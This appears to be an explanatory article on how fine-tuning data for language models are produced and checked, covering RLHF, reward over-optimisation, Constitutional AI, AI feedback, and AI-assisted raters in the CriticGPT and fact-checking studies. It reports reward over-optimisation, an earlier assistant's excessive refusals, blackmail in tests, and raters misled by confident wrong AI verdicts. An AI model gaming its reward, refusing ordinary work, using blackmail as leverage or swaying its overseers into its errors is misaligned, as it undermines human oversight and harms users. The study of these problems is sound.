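# AI-assisted feedback and human oversight of the data used to fine-tune language models

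## How fine-tuning data are made and who checks them

Fine-tuning is the part of training that turns a large language model, a program that continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It uses example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. In the first such systems, people wrote the answers and made the judgements. Developers now use far more of this material than people can write or even read, and other language models produce and grade much of it. People still take part, but at fewer points.

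### One prompt through the stages

Training starts with pre-training, the largest stage. Developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its parameters so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) more accurately. The result is a base model.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an early project, from 2020, to train models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to start gymnastics. A base model might continue the text with more of the post, a stranger's reply or perhaps a summary, since any of these could appear on the internet. Pre-training does not teach it that the summary is what is wanted.

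Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does that. Developers pair the prompt $x$ with an example answer $y$, here the short summary that the poster wrote himself, and train the model to reproduce it. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives it. This is the same negative log-likelihood that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give for pre-training, with the sum restricted to the answer. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; at probability 0.9 it adds 0.11. Quality appears nowhere in the formula, so a sloppy example pulls on the model just as a careful one does.

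Good example answers are slow to write. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one. The next stage therefore collects choices between answers. Suppose a rater sees two summaries of the gymnastics post. One asks whether 28 is too old to begin. The other, which OpenAI published, asks whether it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA", which is fluent but misstates the poster's worry. The rater picks the first, and the two summaries, labeled with that choice, form a preference pair.

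A reward model turns many such pairs into a score. Developers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number $r$, and train it so that preferred answers score higher. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, links scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports how the reward model's scores changed when people made small improvements to summaries. One edit raised the score by 1.0, which the formula converts into a probability of 0.73 that a rater prefers the edited version. Another edit, which its writer also considered an improvement, lowered the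 score by 0.64, giving a probability of 0.35, so the reward model got this one wrong. Training minimises $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the choice the rater actually made. With a gap of 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if not.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes summaries of further posts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever scores well. The quantity to maximise is

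$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the model as SFT left it, and $\beta$ the strength of a penalty for drifting away from it. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the raters. Stiennon and colleagues varied its strength and had raters judge the results. With light optimisation the summaries improved. With more they got worse, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. The gymnastics post came out as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and carried on in that vein. This is over-optimisation: the score rises while real quality falls.

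The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward model is trained on human preferences. RLHF is still in use, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an RLHF stage with newly collected preference data and a reward model that writes out reasoning before it scores. Many developers also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. A program can check a sum or count paragraphs but can't tell whether a summary is good, so most ordinary requests still need a person or a model to judge the answers. A language model prompted to grade answers is called an LLM judge. When a model's labels, scores or critiques become training data, they are called AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, for instance,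 a model labels pairs using written principles.

### What a rater can get through

The 64,832 comparisons used in the Reddit project took thousands of hours of rater time. Current datasets are much larger. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released a family of models with all their training data. The sets for Olmo 3's chat version contain 2,152,112 SFT examples and 259,922 preference pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). *Jais 3* (2026), which reports on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes an SFT run on 22.2 million examples of roughly 1,800 tokens each. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron mixture has over 40 million samples, according to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026).

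*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) timed annotators as they chose the better of two long answers about a source document. Each comparison took 419 seconds on average, or 8.6 an hour. Expert raters in *JudgmentBench* (2026) completed 3,069 scores and comparisons in 242 hours, about 13 an hour, and their work had an estimated value of $48,500. The table assumes 419 seconds for each preference pair, half that for each single SFT example, which is generous, and 2,000 hours in a working year.

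| Dataset | Items | Hours for one reading | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 chat version, preference pairs | 259,922 | 30,000 | 15 |
| Olmo 3 chat version, SFT examples | 2,152,112 | 125,000 | 63 |
| Jais 3, SFT examples | 22.2 million | 1.3 million | 650 |

These figures are rough, since short answers take less time and the long ones in the timing study were deliberately demanding. Still, a rich developer could pay for the work in the first row, though no plausible budget would cover the last. At $125 an hour, the lower of the two rates in *JudgmentBench*, the first row comes to about $3.8 million, and Lambert describes teams spending hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on human data. But a new model needs new preference pairs, because, as Lambert notes, they work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a close relative.

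A single rater's judgment also has limited reliability, because raters disagree. In the Reddit project, raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time, so the researchers, who wrote the instructions, were about as consistent as the raters. Taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on the comparisons where this was possible. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

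Later work mostly reports kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. CH-Wang and colleagues found 0.47 on their long answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 for 40,476 pairs, labeled by more than 6,400 annotators who were not allowed to use language models. Filtering probably raised that figure, because the team collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.389 for the unfiltered annotations of HelpSteer2, an earlier set in the same series with a slightly different rating task, and 0.268 for a second dataset, MultiPref.

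Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of answers that raters disagreed on and traced most of the disagreements to taste (how long an answer should be, whether it should use headings) or to prompts that allowed more than one reading, rather than to carelessness. They also found that standard reward models predict a clear winner on these pairs much as they do on pairs where everyone agrees. Hiring more raters would average out mistakes from inattention, but it can't produce a right answer where people want different things.

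### The jobs people can keep

If people can't read all the data, they have to choose what to check. The Reddit project illustrates the options because people did every job in it. Researchers wrote instructions for raters to weigh how well a summary captures the post above clarity, accuracy and style, in roughly that order. About 80 contractors did the labelling. To check samples of their work, the researchers gave every rater some questions from a shared pool, which made up 10 to 20% of the total, and occasionally did the task themselves. Raters also tested the trained model, and preferred one version's summaries to the posters' own about 70% of the time.

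That test revealed a bias that no inspection of single labels would have shown, because each label may have been defensible and the pattern appeared only across thousands of them. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models had drifted to the maximum length allowed. With length held equal, the 70% figure fell to 65%.

AI has most visibly taken over the job of labelling. For Jais 3, two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, generated, scored and fact-checked a set of 1.38 million questions and answers about Arab countries. Both models checked every example, and the pipeline rejected those that both flagged. For 220,511 examples from the topics most prone to error, it also compared the answers with a fixed copy of Arabic Wikipedia. The human role was to set the rules for which topics to cover, what score is high enough and what counts as evidence. *Jais 3* acknowledges that fact-checking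 from a model's memory misses errors that the generator and both judges share. For a separate translation set, Gemma 4 wrote all 812,160 examples and then graded them.

It is hard to know how much the leading companies use AI-generated data in training. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues say that training now often includes synthetic data made from written specifications, while human feedback "continues to play a central role".

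Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and they use the phrase for two difficulties that need different remedies. One is that there are too many items. Sampling helps with that: if 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen examples are bad, the rate in the whole set is about 5%, give or take 1.4 points, whether the set holds a million examples or forty million. (Rare faults slip through. If one example in 100,000 is harmful, Jais 3 would contain 222 of them, and a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any.)

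The other difficulty is that a single item may be too hard to judge. In 2020, OpenAI gave the example of an answer that a person would need a lot of research to verify. Checking a smaller sample doesn't help if the verdict on each item is unreliable. OpenAI proposed giving raters tools, possibly AI tools, that let them evaluate faster and more accurately. But raters may also accept a tool's mistakes, including some they would have caught alone, which is known as over-reliance.

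### Three open questions

AI can take over part of this work while people still supply the preferences. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to choose the better answer and mark the passages they disliked, then had a model rewrite those passages one at a time. The marking added 9% to the annotators' time, and each comparison yielded about ten preference pairs instead of one. In human comparisons, the model trained on the rewrites came out well ahead of the one trained on plain choices, with an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) of 1634 against 1465. The study used one small model and 277 annotated answers, so it shows little more than that the idea can work.

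People who check the data still miss some faults, because the faults are too rare to appear in a sample, too subtle for a rater to notice, or part of the raters' own preferences. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found that users gave them a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This approval was presumably sincere, and a developer who trained a model on it would get more conversations of this kind.

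A small SFT set may make a behaviour learned in pre-training rare without removing the model's ability to produce it. Suppose a base model answers some kind of question with an insult one time in five, and after SFT on a thousand polite answers the rate falls to one in ten thousand. The model may have lost the ability to produce the insult, or it may still produce it as readily as before when given a prompt unlike the thousand it trained on. The SFT loss gives little reason to assume the ability is gone, since it only raises the probability of the example answers after the example prompts and has no term for the model's behaviour on other prompts. The penalty in RLHF also discourages the model from moving far from what it was before RLHF.

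A low rate on the test prompts is consistent with either account. Telling them apart requires another kind of measurement, such as a relearning test, in which researchers briefly retrain the model to see whether the ability returns faster than it would be learned from scratch. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists understanding how fine-tuning changes a pre-trained model and removing unknown undesirable capabilities among the field's unsolved problems.

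## Constitutional AI: preference labels made from written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to deal with harmful requests without asking anyone to label answers as harmful. People wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model took over part of the rater's job by applying the principles to individual answers.

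Anthropic developed Constitutional AI partly to reduce costs and partly to fix a fault in its previous assistant, which often refused to discuss controversial topics and could get stuck refusing for the rest of a conversation. The crowdworkers who labelled that assistant's training data had rewarded evasive answers. The models of 2022 are long out of date, but Anthropic's current training methods grew out of Constitutional AI.

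### Critique and revision

The researchers started from a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful. In one prompt, they asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model recommended going at a busy time and taking small things such as candy and gum.

The researchers then instructed the model to point out what was harmful in its answer, and after that to rewrite the answer. Each pair of instructions was one of 16 principles, many of them nearly alike, and each round used one drawn at random. The first critique was that the answer gave practical advice on committing a crime. The rewritten answer advised against theft and suggested food banks or assistance programs to anyone who had trouble affording groceries.

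Three more rounds followed. In the second, the model called its answer perfect but changed a few words. In the third, it criticized the answer for not mentioning that theft is illegal, although the answer already did, and added a request not to commit a crime. The principle drawn for the fourth round was apparently about suitability for young children, and the model removed the mention of the law.

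Bai and colleagues found that the model's critiques were often inaccurate. The first revision still usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made minor improvements. The team also tried asking for a rewrite without a critique. Small models did worse this way, but for large models it made no noticeable difference. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That reason seems weak, since a critique that is often wrong and hardly affects the revision is poor evidence of why the answer changed.

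The team then ran SFT on the revisions from every round, starting from a base model rather than the helpful model that had written them. Four rounds on 182,831 prompts produced about 731,000 revisions. People had written 42,496 of these prompts while red teaming, or trying to get earlier models to give harmful answers, and a model wrote the other 140,335. To keep the new model useful, the team also trained it on the helpful model's ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless prompts written by people.

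### From a principle to a label

The second phase is RLHF, except that a model replaces the human rater for questions of harm. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt. Suppose that both answers to the grocery question decline, but answer A mentions food banks and answer B lectures the user about thieves. A base model receives the conversation, a principle and the two answers as options, followed by the words "The answer is:". The principle is again drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle is to choose the less harmful answer, but not one that is too preachy.

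The label records the model's probabilities for both letters. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.42 and "B" 0.18, dividing by their sum gives $q = 0.70$ for A. The preference model, which is Anthropic's name for a reward model, trains on that fraction with the loss

$$L = -q \log P - (1-q)\log(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that A is the preferred answer. The loss is lowest when $P = q$, and for that the two scores must differ by $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, here 0.85. A hard label, with $q = 1$, has no such resting point and keeps pushing the scores apart. Soft labels worked much better, and Bai and colleagues suspect the reason is that the base model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices it makes with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

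The researchers also let the labelling model reason step by step before it chose. The reasoning made it noticeably more accurate on a set of 438 test comparisons, but also led it to assign nearly all the probability to the answer it had argued for. They therefore clamped $q$ to between 0.40 and 0.60, so the target score difference for any label is at most 0.41. Without the clamp, the final assistant gave more extreme responses.

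Each red-team prompt yielded one comparison, so AI supplied 182,831 labels about harm. The preference model trained on these and on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the labels. People also wrote the principles and the worked examples that showed the models how to critique and label. Crowdworkers then made about 18,400 comparisons to test the results.

After reinforcement learning, the assistant answered the grocery question by saying that theft is wrong and harms store employees. It suggested assistance programs, a job or help from family, and ended by offering support. Anthropic's comparison model, trained on human labels for both harm and helpfulness, replied, "I'm sorry. I won't respond."

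Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than the comparison model at a similar level of helpfulness. But the test favoured the new assistant, because by then Anthropic was telling crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, and the human labels used to train the comparison model predated that instruction. Part of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than from using an AI instead of people to apply them. Collecting new human labels under the later instruction would have separated the two effects, but Bai and colleagues did not do this.

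A practical strength of constitutional AI is that researchers can change the preference labels by rewriting the principles. Too much reinforcement learning over-optimised the assistant, which turned harsh or added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy and accusatory answers, and the behaviour seemed to improve. With human raters, they would have had to pay for new labels to make the same change.

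### Human and AI labels compared

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, directly compared human and AI preference labels at Google. They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, with the data from OpenAI's project, and helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, with data from Anthropic. People had already labelled all the pairs of responses, and the team had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label them again. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS.

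The order of the two answers affects which one a model prefers. When the answers were swapped, PaLM 2 L chose the same position in 18% of pairs, usually the first, and PaLM 2 XS did so in 56%, almost always the second. Lee and colleagues therefore had the model label each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If a labeller always gives the first answer a probability of 0.8, answer A gets 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, which averages to 0.5, a tie.

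With this correction and the best prompt, PaLM 2 L matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compared this with an estimated 73–77% agreement between people. The comparison is biased in the model's favor, because the 78% comes only from pairs on which the human rater was confident. Agreement on the two dialogue tasks was lower, at 69% and 72% with the best prompts.

For summaries and helpful dialogue, three human evaluators then ranked each set of answers from best to worst, without ties. The answers were to posts and conversations that the team had kept out of training. The table shows how often the evaluators preferred the first-named model. It also includes an estimate for answers of equal length, because trained models tend to write longer answers and people tend to like longer answers.

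| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT only | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against SFT only | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Human and AI labels worked equally well on these two tasks. For harmless dialogue, evaluators judged 64% of answers harmless after SFT alone, 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. AI labels did clearly better on this measure, but an unhelpful refusal also counts as harmless. Adding AI labels to human ones did not improve summaries. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

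Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. In this variant, direct RLAIF, a model grades each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is the average grade weighted by the model's probabilities,

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A grader that puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8 gives $s = 7.5$. An ordinary reward model learns from answers that the student wrote before reinforcement learning, and it becomes less reliable as the student's answers change. Direct grading avoids this, though the grader has to run on every answer. With PaLM 2 XS as grader, evaluators preferred the result to SFT alone 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. They also preferred it, 60% of the time, to a model trained through a reward model on labels from the same small labeller.

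### Does the judge have to be stronger?

In the main Google experiment a large model judged a small one, so the small one may simply have absorbed some of the larger model's ability. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) raised a similar objection in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many open models of the time first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then learned from the preferences of GPT-4, a stronger model. The second stage raised win rates, often by more than ten points. But for every base model the researchers tried, SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the two-stage version. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when the researchers used Claude instead of GPT-4.

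The test should have favoured feedback, because the same model, using the same prompt, labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers. Sharma and colleagues' explanation for the result is that a judge can only choose among the answers it is given. They simulated a task with 100 possible answers, in which the teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. The student improved after learning from 500,000 comparisons between its own answers, but remained well below a student that copied the teacher.

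AI feedback can improve a model even when the labeller is no larger than the model being trained. When Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS to label summaries for a student of the same size, evaluators preferred the student to a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning 68% of the time. With the large labeller, the figure was 71%, a difference that could be due to chance. At equal summary length, both figures were 59%. This is surprising, because the small labeller matched human choices on only 63% of pairs. In the direct RLAIF test on helpful dialogue, the student started as the same model as the grader.

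So a judge need not be stronger than its student. But Sharma and colleagues raise a slightly different objection, which concerns the gap between the judge and whoever wrote the SFT answers. Reddit posters wrote those answers for the summary task, and their summaries left plenty of room for improvement, since evaluators preferred the AI-trained ones 79% of the time. Constitutional AI is a better counterexample because models from one series both wrote the revisions and labelled the pairs, and reinforcement learning still made the assistant less harmful than SFT had.

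*Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) uses a fairly small model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama2-Chat, as the judge. The model wrote its own answer, criticised the candidate answers by comparing them with it, and then chose between them using a principle as vague as "best for humanity". Models trained on the resulting preference labels improved on benchmarks.

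Copying a better model's answers may well be cheaper for a developer who has access to them, but a developer whose own model is already among the best has no better model to copy. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their result to human feedback, because people find good answers much harder to write than to recognise.

### Random errors and shared ones

AI labels tend to contain less random noise than human ones. A model with random sampling switched off gives much the same label each time it gets the same prompt, whereas people get tired and interpret instructions differently. But consistent labels can still be wrong, and systematic errors harm training in different ways than random ones do.

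Suppose people prefer a concise answer to a longer one 60% of the time. If one label in ten flips at random, the concise answer still wins 58% of comparisons, and with enough labels a reward model will rank it first. Suppose instead that the labeller favours the longer answer by one point of score, measured in log-odds. The concise answer's lead of 0.41 becomes a deficit of 0.59, and it wins only 36% of comparisons. More labels would only make the estimate of that 36% more precise.

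When one model labels all the data, there are no disagreements between labellers to signal possible errors. Crowdworkers can share biases too, as Anthropic's did when they rewarded evasion, but their errors are at least partly independent, so disagreements can reveal them. Swapping the order of two responses exposes order bias, but there is no equally simple test for a preference for a certain tone. Bai and colleagues used 16 principles, which made their preference model more robust to the wording of any one of them, but the same model interpreted all 16, so its biases could still affect all the labels.

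Liu and colleagues describe the switch to AI labels as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with an AI proxy. The result then depends on how inaccurate the proxy is and how that error carries through training. A limited set of human labels can help correct the error. Lee and colleagues warn that training may amplify a labeller's biases, and they recommend expert human labels as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

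### The constitution of January 2026

Anthropic has used Constitutional AI to train Claude since 2023. In January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with a longer document. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the length at more than 35,000 tokens. Some of the text was already public because Richard Weiss had extracted it from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the extracted text in training.

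Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations to which it is relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The responses and rankings correspond roughly to the two phases of the 2022 method. The post does not state how much of this data there is, what share of the labels people still provide, or how anyone checks the rankings. To reduce blackmail in tests, Anthropic has since had answers rewritten to fit the constitution.

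The larger change is in the principles the labelling model has to apply. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) keep a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise prefer explained reasons and judgement to rules. They give the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic. They fear that training Claude to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the user might teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person.

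Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgement makes a model's behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. The same is presumably true of labels. A person can check fairly quickly whether a model picked the less preachy of two answers, but checking whether it correctly weighed the priorities in a long document takes much more work. Claude models also contributed to the constitution and gave feedback on it, so a bias they share could affect both the constitution and the labels made from it. Anthropic also cautions that Claude's behaviour may not match the constitution.

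### Whose judgement the labels carry

When a model picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give, it is unclear whose idea of wisdom it applies. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, raters stand in for the designers, who may overrule them freely. Under *evidence*, raters inform the designers about something independent of them, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Under *authority*, raters have a right to settle the matter because they represent the public, as a small legislature might.

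The right way to check raters depends on their role. A designer who wants raters to extend the designer's own judgment can grade a sample of their work and drop those who disagree. Dropping them would ruin a survey of community standards, where disagreement is part of the finding, and would defeat the purpose of giving the public a say.

Coyne describes Constitutional AI as a mixture. Anthropic's staff chose the principles, which is extension. The model then applied them using what it had learned from pre-training text about how people use words like "harmful", which Coyne treats as a kind of evidence, or possibly authority. This evidence is odd because the people who wrote that text are not a representative sample and never saw the question.

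The 2026 constitution leans towards extension. Askell and colleagues call the document the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and where Claude's principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say. For Coyne, one advantage of extension is that responsibility stays with the developer. A company that credits its raters with independent judgement while steering them closely can appear to shed responsibility it still has.

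However, using labels to extend the designers' judgement gives a few people a great deal of power over questions on which the public reasonably disagrees. Coyne would therefore split the work by subject. Designers could settle matters of tone, people with relevant knowledge could judge a medication dose, and a representative group could decide whether an assistant should take a stand on a political controversy. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative selects the principles. The labels then extend that group's judgement instead of the company's, but a model still interprets each principle for each pair of answers.

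## Google DeepMind's fact-checking study: raters working with an AI assistant

Constitutional AI removes people from individual judgements about harm. Developers can instead keep human raters and use AI to help with answers that are hard to check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, describes two ways to do this. In rater assistance, a person sees AI output, such as a critique of the answer, before giving a label. In hybridisation, the person and the AI work separately and developers combine their labels, for instance by using the AI's label where the AI is confident and the person's elsewhere. The main danger of rater assistance is that raters rely too much on the AI, especially if it gives a persuasive explanation along with its verdict.

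A Google DeepMind team tested both methods on fact-checking. OpenAI had already tried rater assistance on computer code.

### CriticGPT in 2024

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes passages from an answer and comments on what is wrong with each. In one example, from an earlier study, the task was to write a Python function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether a file's full path started with "/safedir", and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass.

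Critics are hard to train with ordinary RLHF because a rater who can't see the bug can't tell which critique is better. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should find. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

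Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had made, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. An earlier rater had already noticed each of the ChatGPT bugs, so the 63% figure doesn't cover bugs that people tend to miss. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

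A critique that lists more problems catches more real bugs and also invents more. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ the number of passages criticised and $\lambda$ the bonus for each passage. Suppose one critique scores 1.0 with two comments and another scores 0.7 with four. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the short one wins, 1.2 to 1.1, and at $\lambda = 0.2$ the long one wins, 1.5 to 1.4. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they disbelieved wrote critiques about as thorough as the model's, with fewer invented bugs. Which setting is best for training remains unknown, because the team would have had to repeat the whole of RLHF for each one.

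The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and, in 24% of cases, lowered the answer's rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some contractors may have accepted faults that didn't exist.

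A less well-known experiment in the same paper comes closest to preference labelling. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one correct and one incorrect, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic was outmatched, because getting a correct solution to problems this hard had taken many samples from ChatGPT, while the critic generated only one critique of each answer.

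### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used a task with clearer answers. They took 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini, Google's assistant, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the reference answer.

The AI rater was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model the team had fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

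The team ran this model 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left 33 on average. They used the majority verdict as the AI's label and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. For example, a split of 20 to 13 gives a confidence of 0.61. Since there are only two verdicts, confidence can't fall below 0.5. The scores were fairly well calibrated.

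The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowdworkers, whom the team recruited for general competence rather than skill at fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time. Their majority vote, from about five ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time.

But the AI did much worse when its outputs disagreed. The team gave people every sentence on which its confidence was 0.62 or lower, 280 in all, or 15% of the set. On those the crowd majority scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. The gain in overall accuracy is the share of sentences sent to people times their lead on those sentences:

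$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) = 0.146 \times 10.8 \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

which takes the total from 87.7% to 89.3%. In sentences, people got about 200 of the 280 right and the AI about 169.

The same figures show that the AI's own errors limit the method's accuracy. The AI must have been right on about 1,513 of the other 1,638 sentences, or 92%, where the crowd majority would have been right on about 82%. That leaves about 125 errors in sentences that no rater sees, compared with 80 in the 280 that people label. Even if people had labelled all 280 correctly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

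Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because accuracy was near its highest there, but they chose it using the same sentences on which they reported the result. The 1.6-point gain is therefore probably slightly overstated. It doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62, since a range of other thresholds below 0.74 also did better than the AI alone.

### Ten ways of helping, or not helping

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which it scored below unassisted raters. Its verdicts on these sentences might well do harm, but its searches might still have turned up something useful. The researchers ran ten experiments with separate groups of raters, one without assistance and nine with different parts of the AI's output. One group saw only the search results, and another saw the results and the selected quotes, which the team called evidence.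 Six more groups saw various combinations that included the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. The last group saw a debate between two outputs with opposite verdicts.

To measure over-reliance, the team compared assisted and unassisted raters on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong. The comparison was needed because a rater who agrees with a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone. If assisted raters did worse, they had given up correct judgements of their own. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters, so its unassisted figure is lower than the majority vote's 71.3%. The value of about 45% is calculated from the other two in its row.

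| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

Only search results with evidence significantly raised raters' overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than chance. Showing the AI's confidence as well didn't prevent this, even though every sentence in the set had a low confidence score. A verdict with a confidence score and no reasoning also caused over-reliance. With a verdict alone, the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the evidence is too weak to conclude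 that this format is safe.

The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If $p$ is the AI's accuracy, $h$ the help when it is right and $d$ the damage when it is wrong, the net change is

$$p\,h - (1-p)\,d$$

For the version with reasoning and verdicts, $h$ is about 14.7 points and $d$ about 16.5. At $p = 0.605$ the two nearly cancel, leaving a gain of 2.4 points. If the AI were right 90% of the time and raters responded in the same way, the gain would be 11.6 points. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see a large improvement, even though raters would be no better at their main job of catching the AI's mistakes.

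Over-reliance also makes majority voting less accurate, because the assistant can persuade most raters of the same mistake. If five raters judge a sentence independently and each is right with probability 0.615, as unassisted raters were on the AI's errors, their majority is right 71% of the time. If over-reliance lowers that probability to 0.45, the majority is right only 41% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. The effect of voting is smaller in practice, because some sentences are hard for everyone, but it goes in the same direction.

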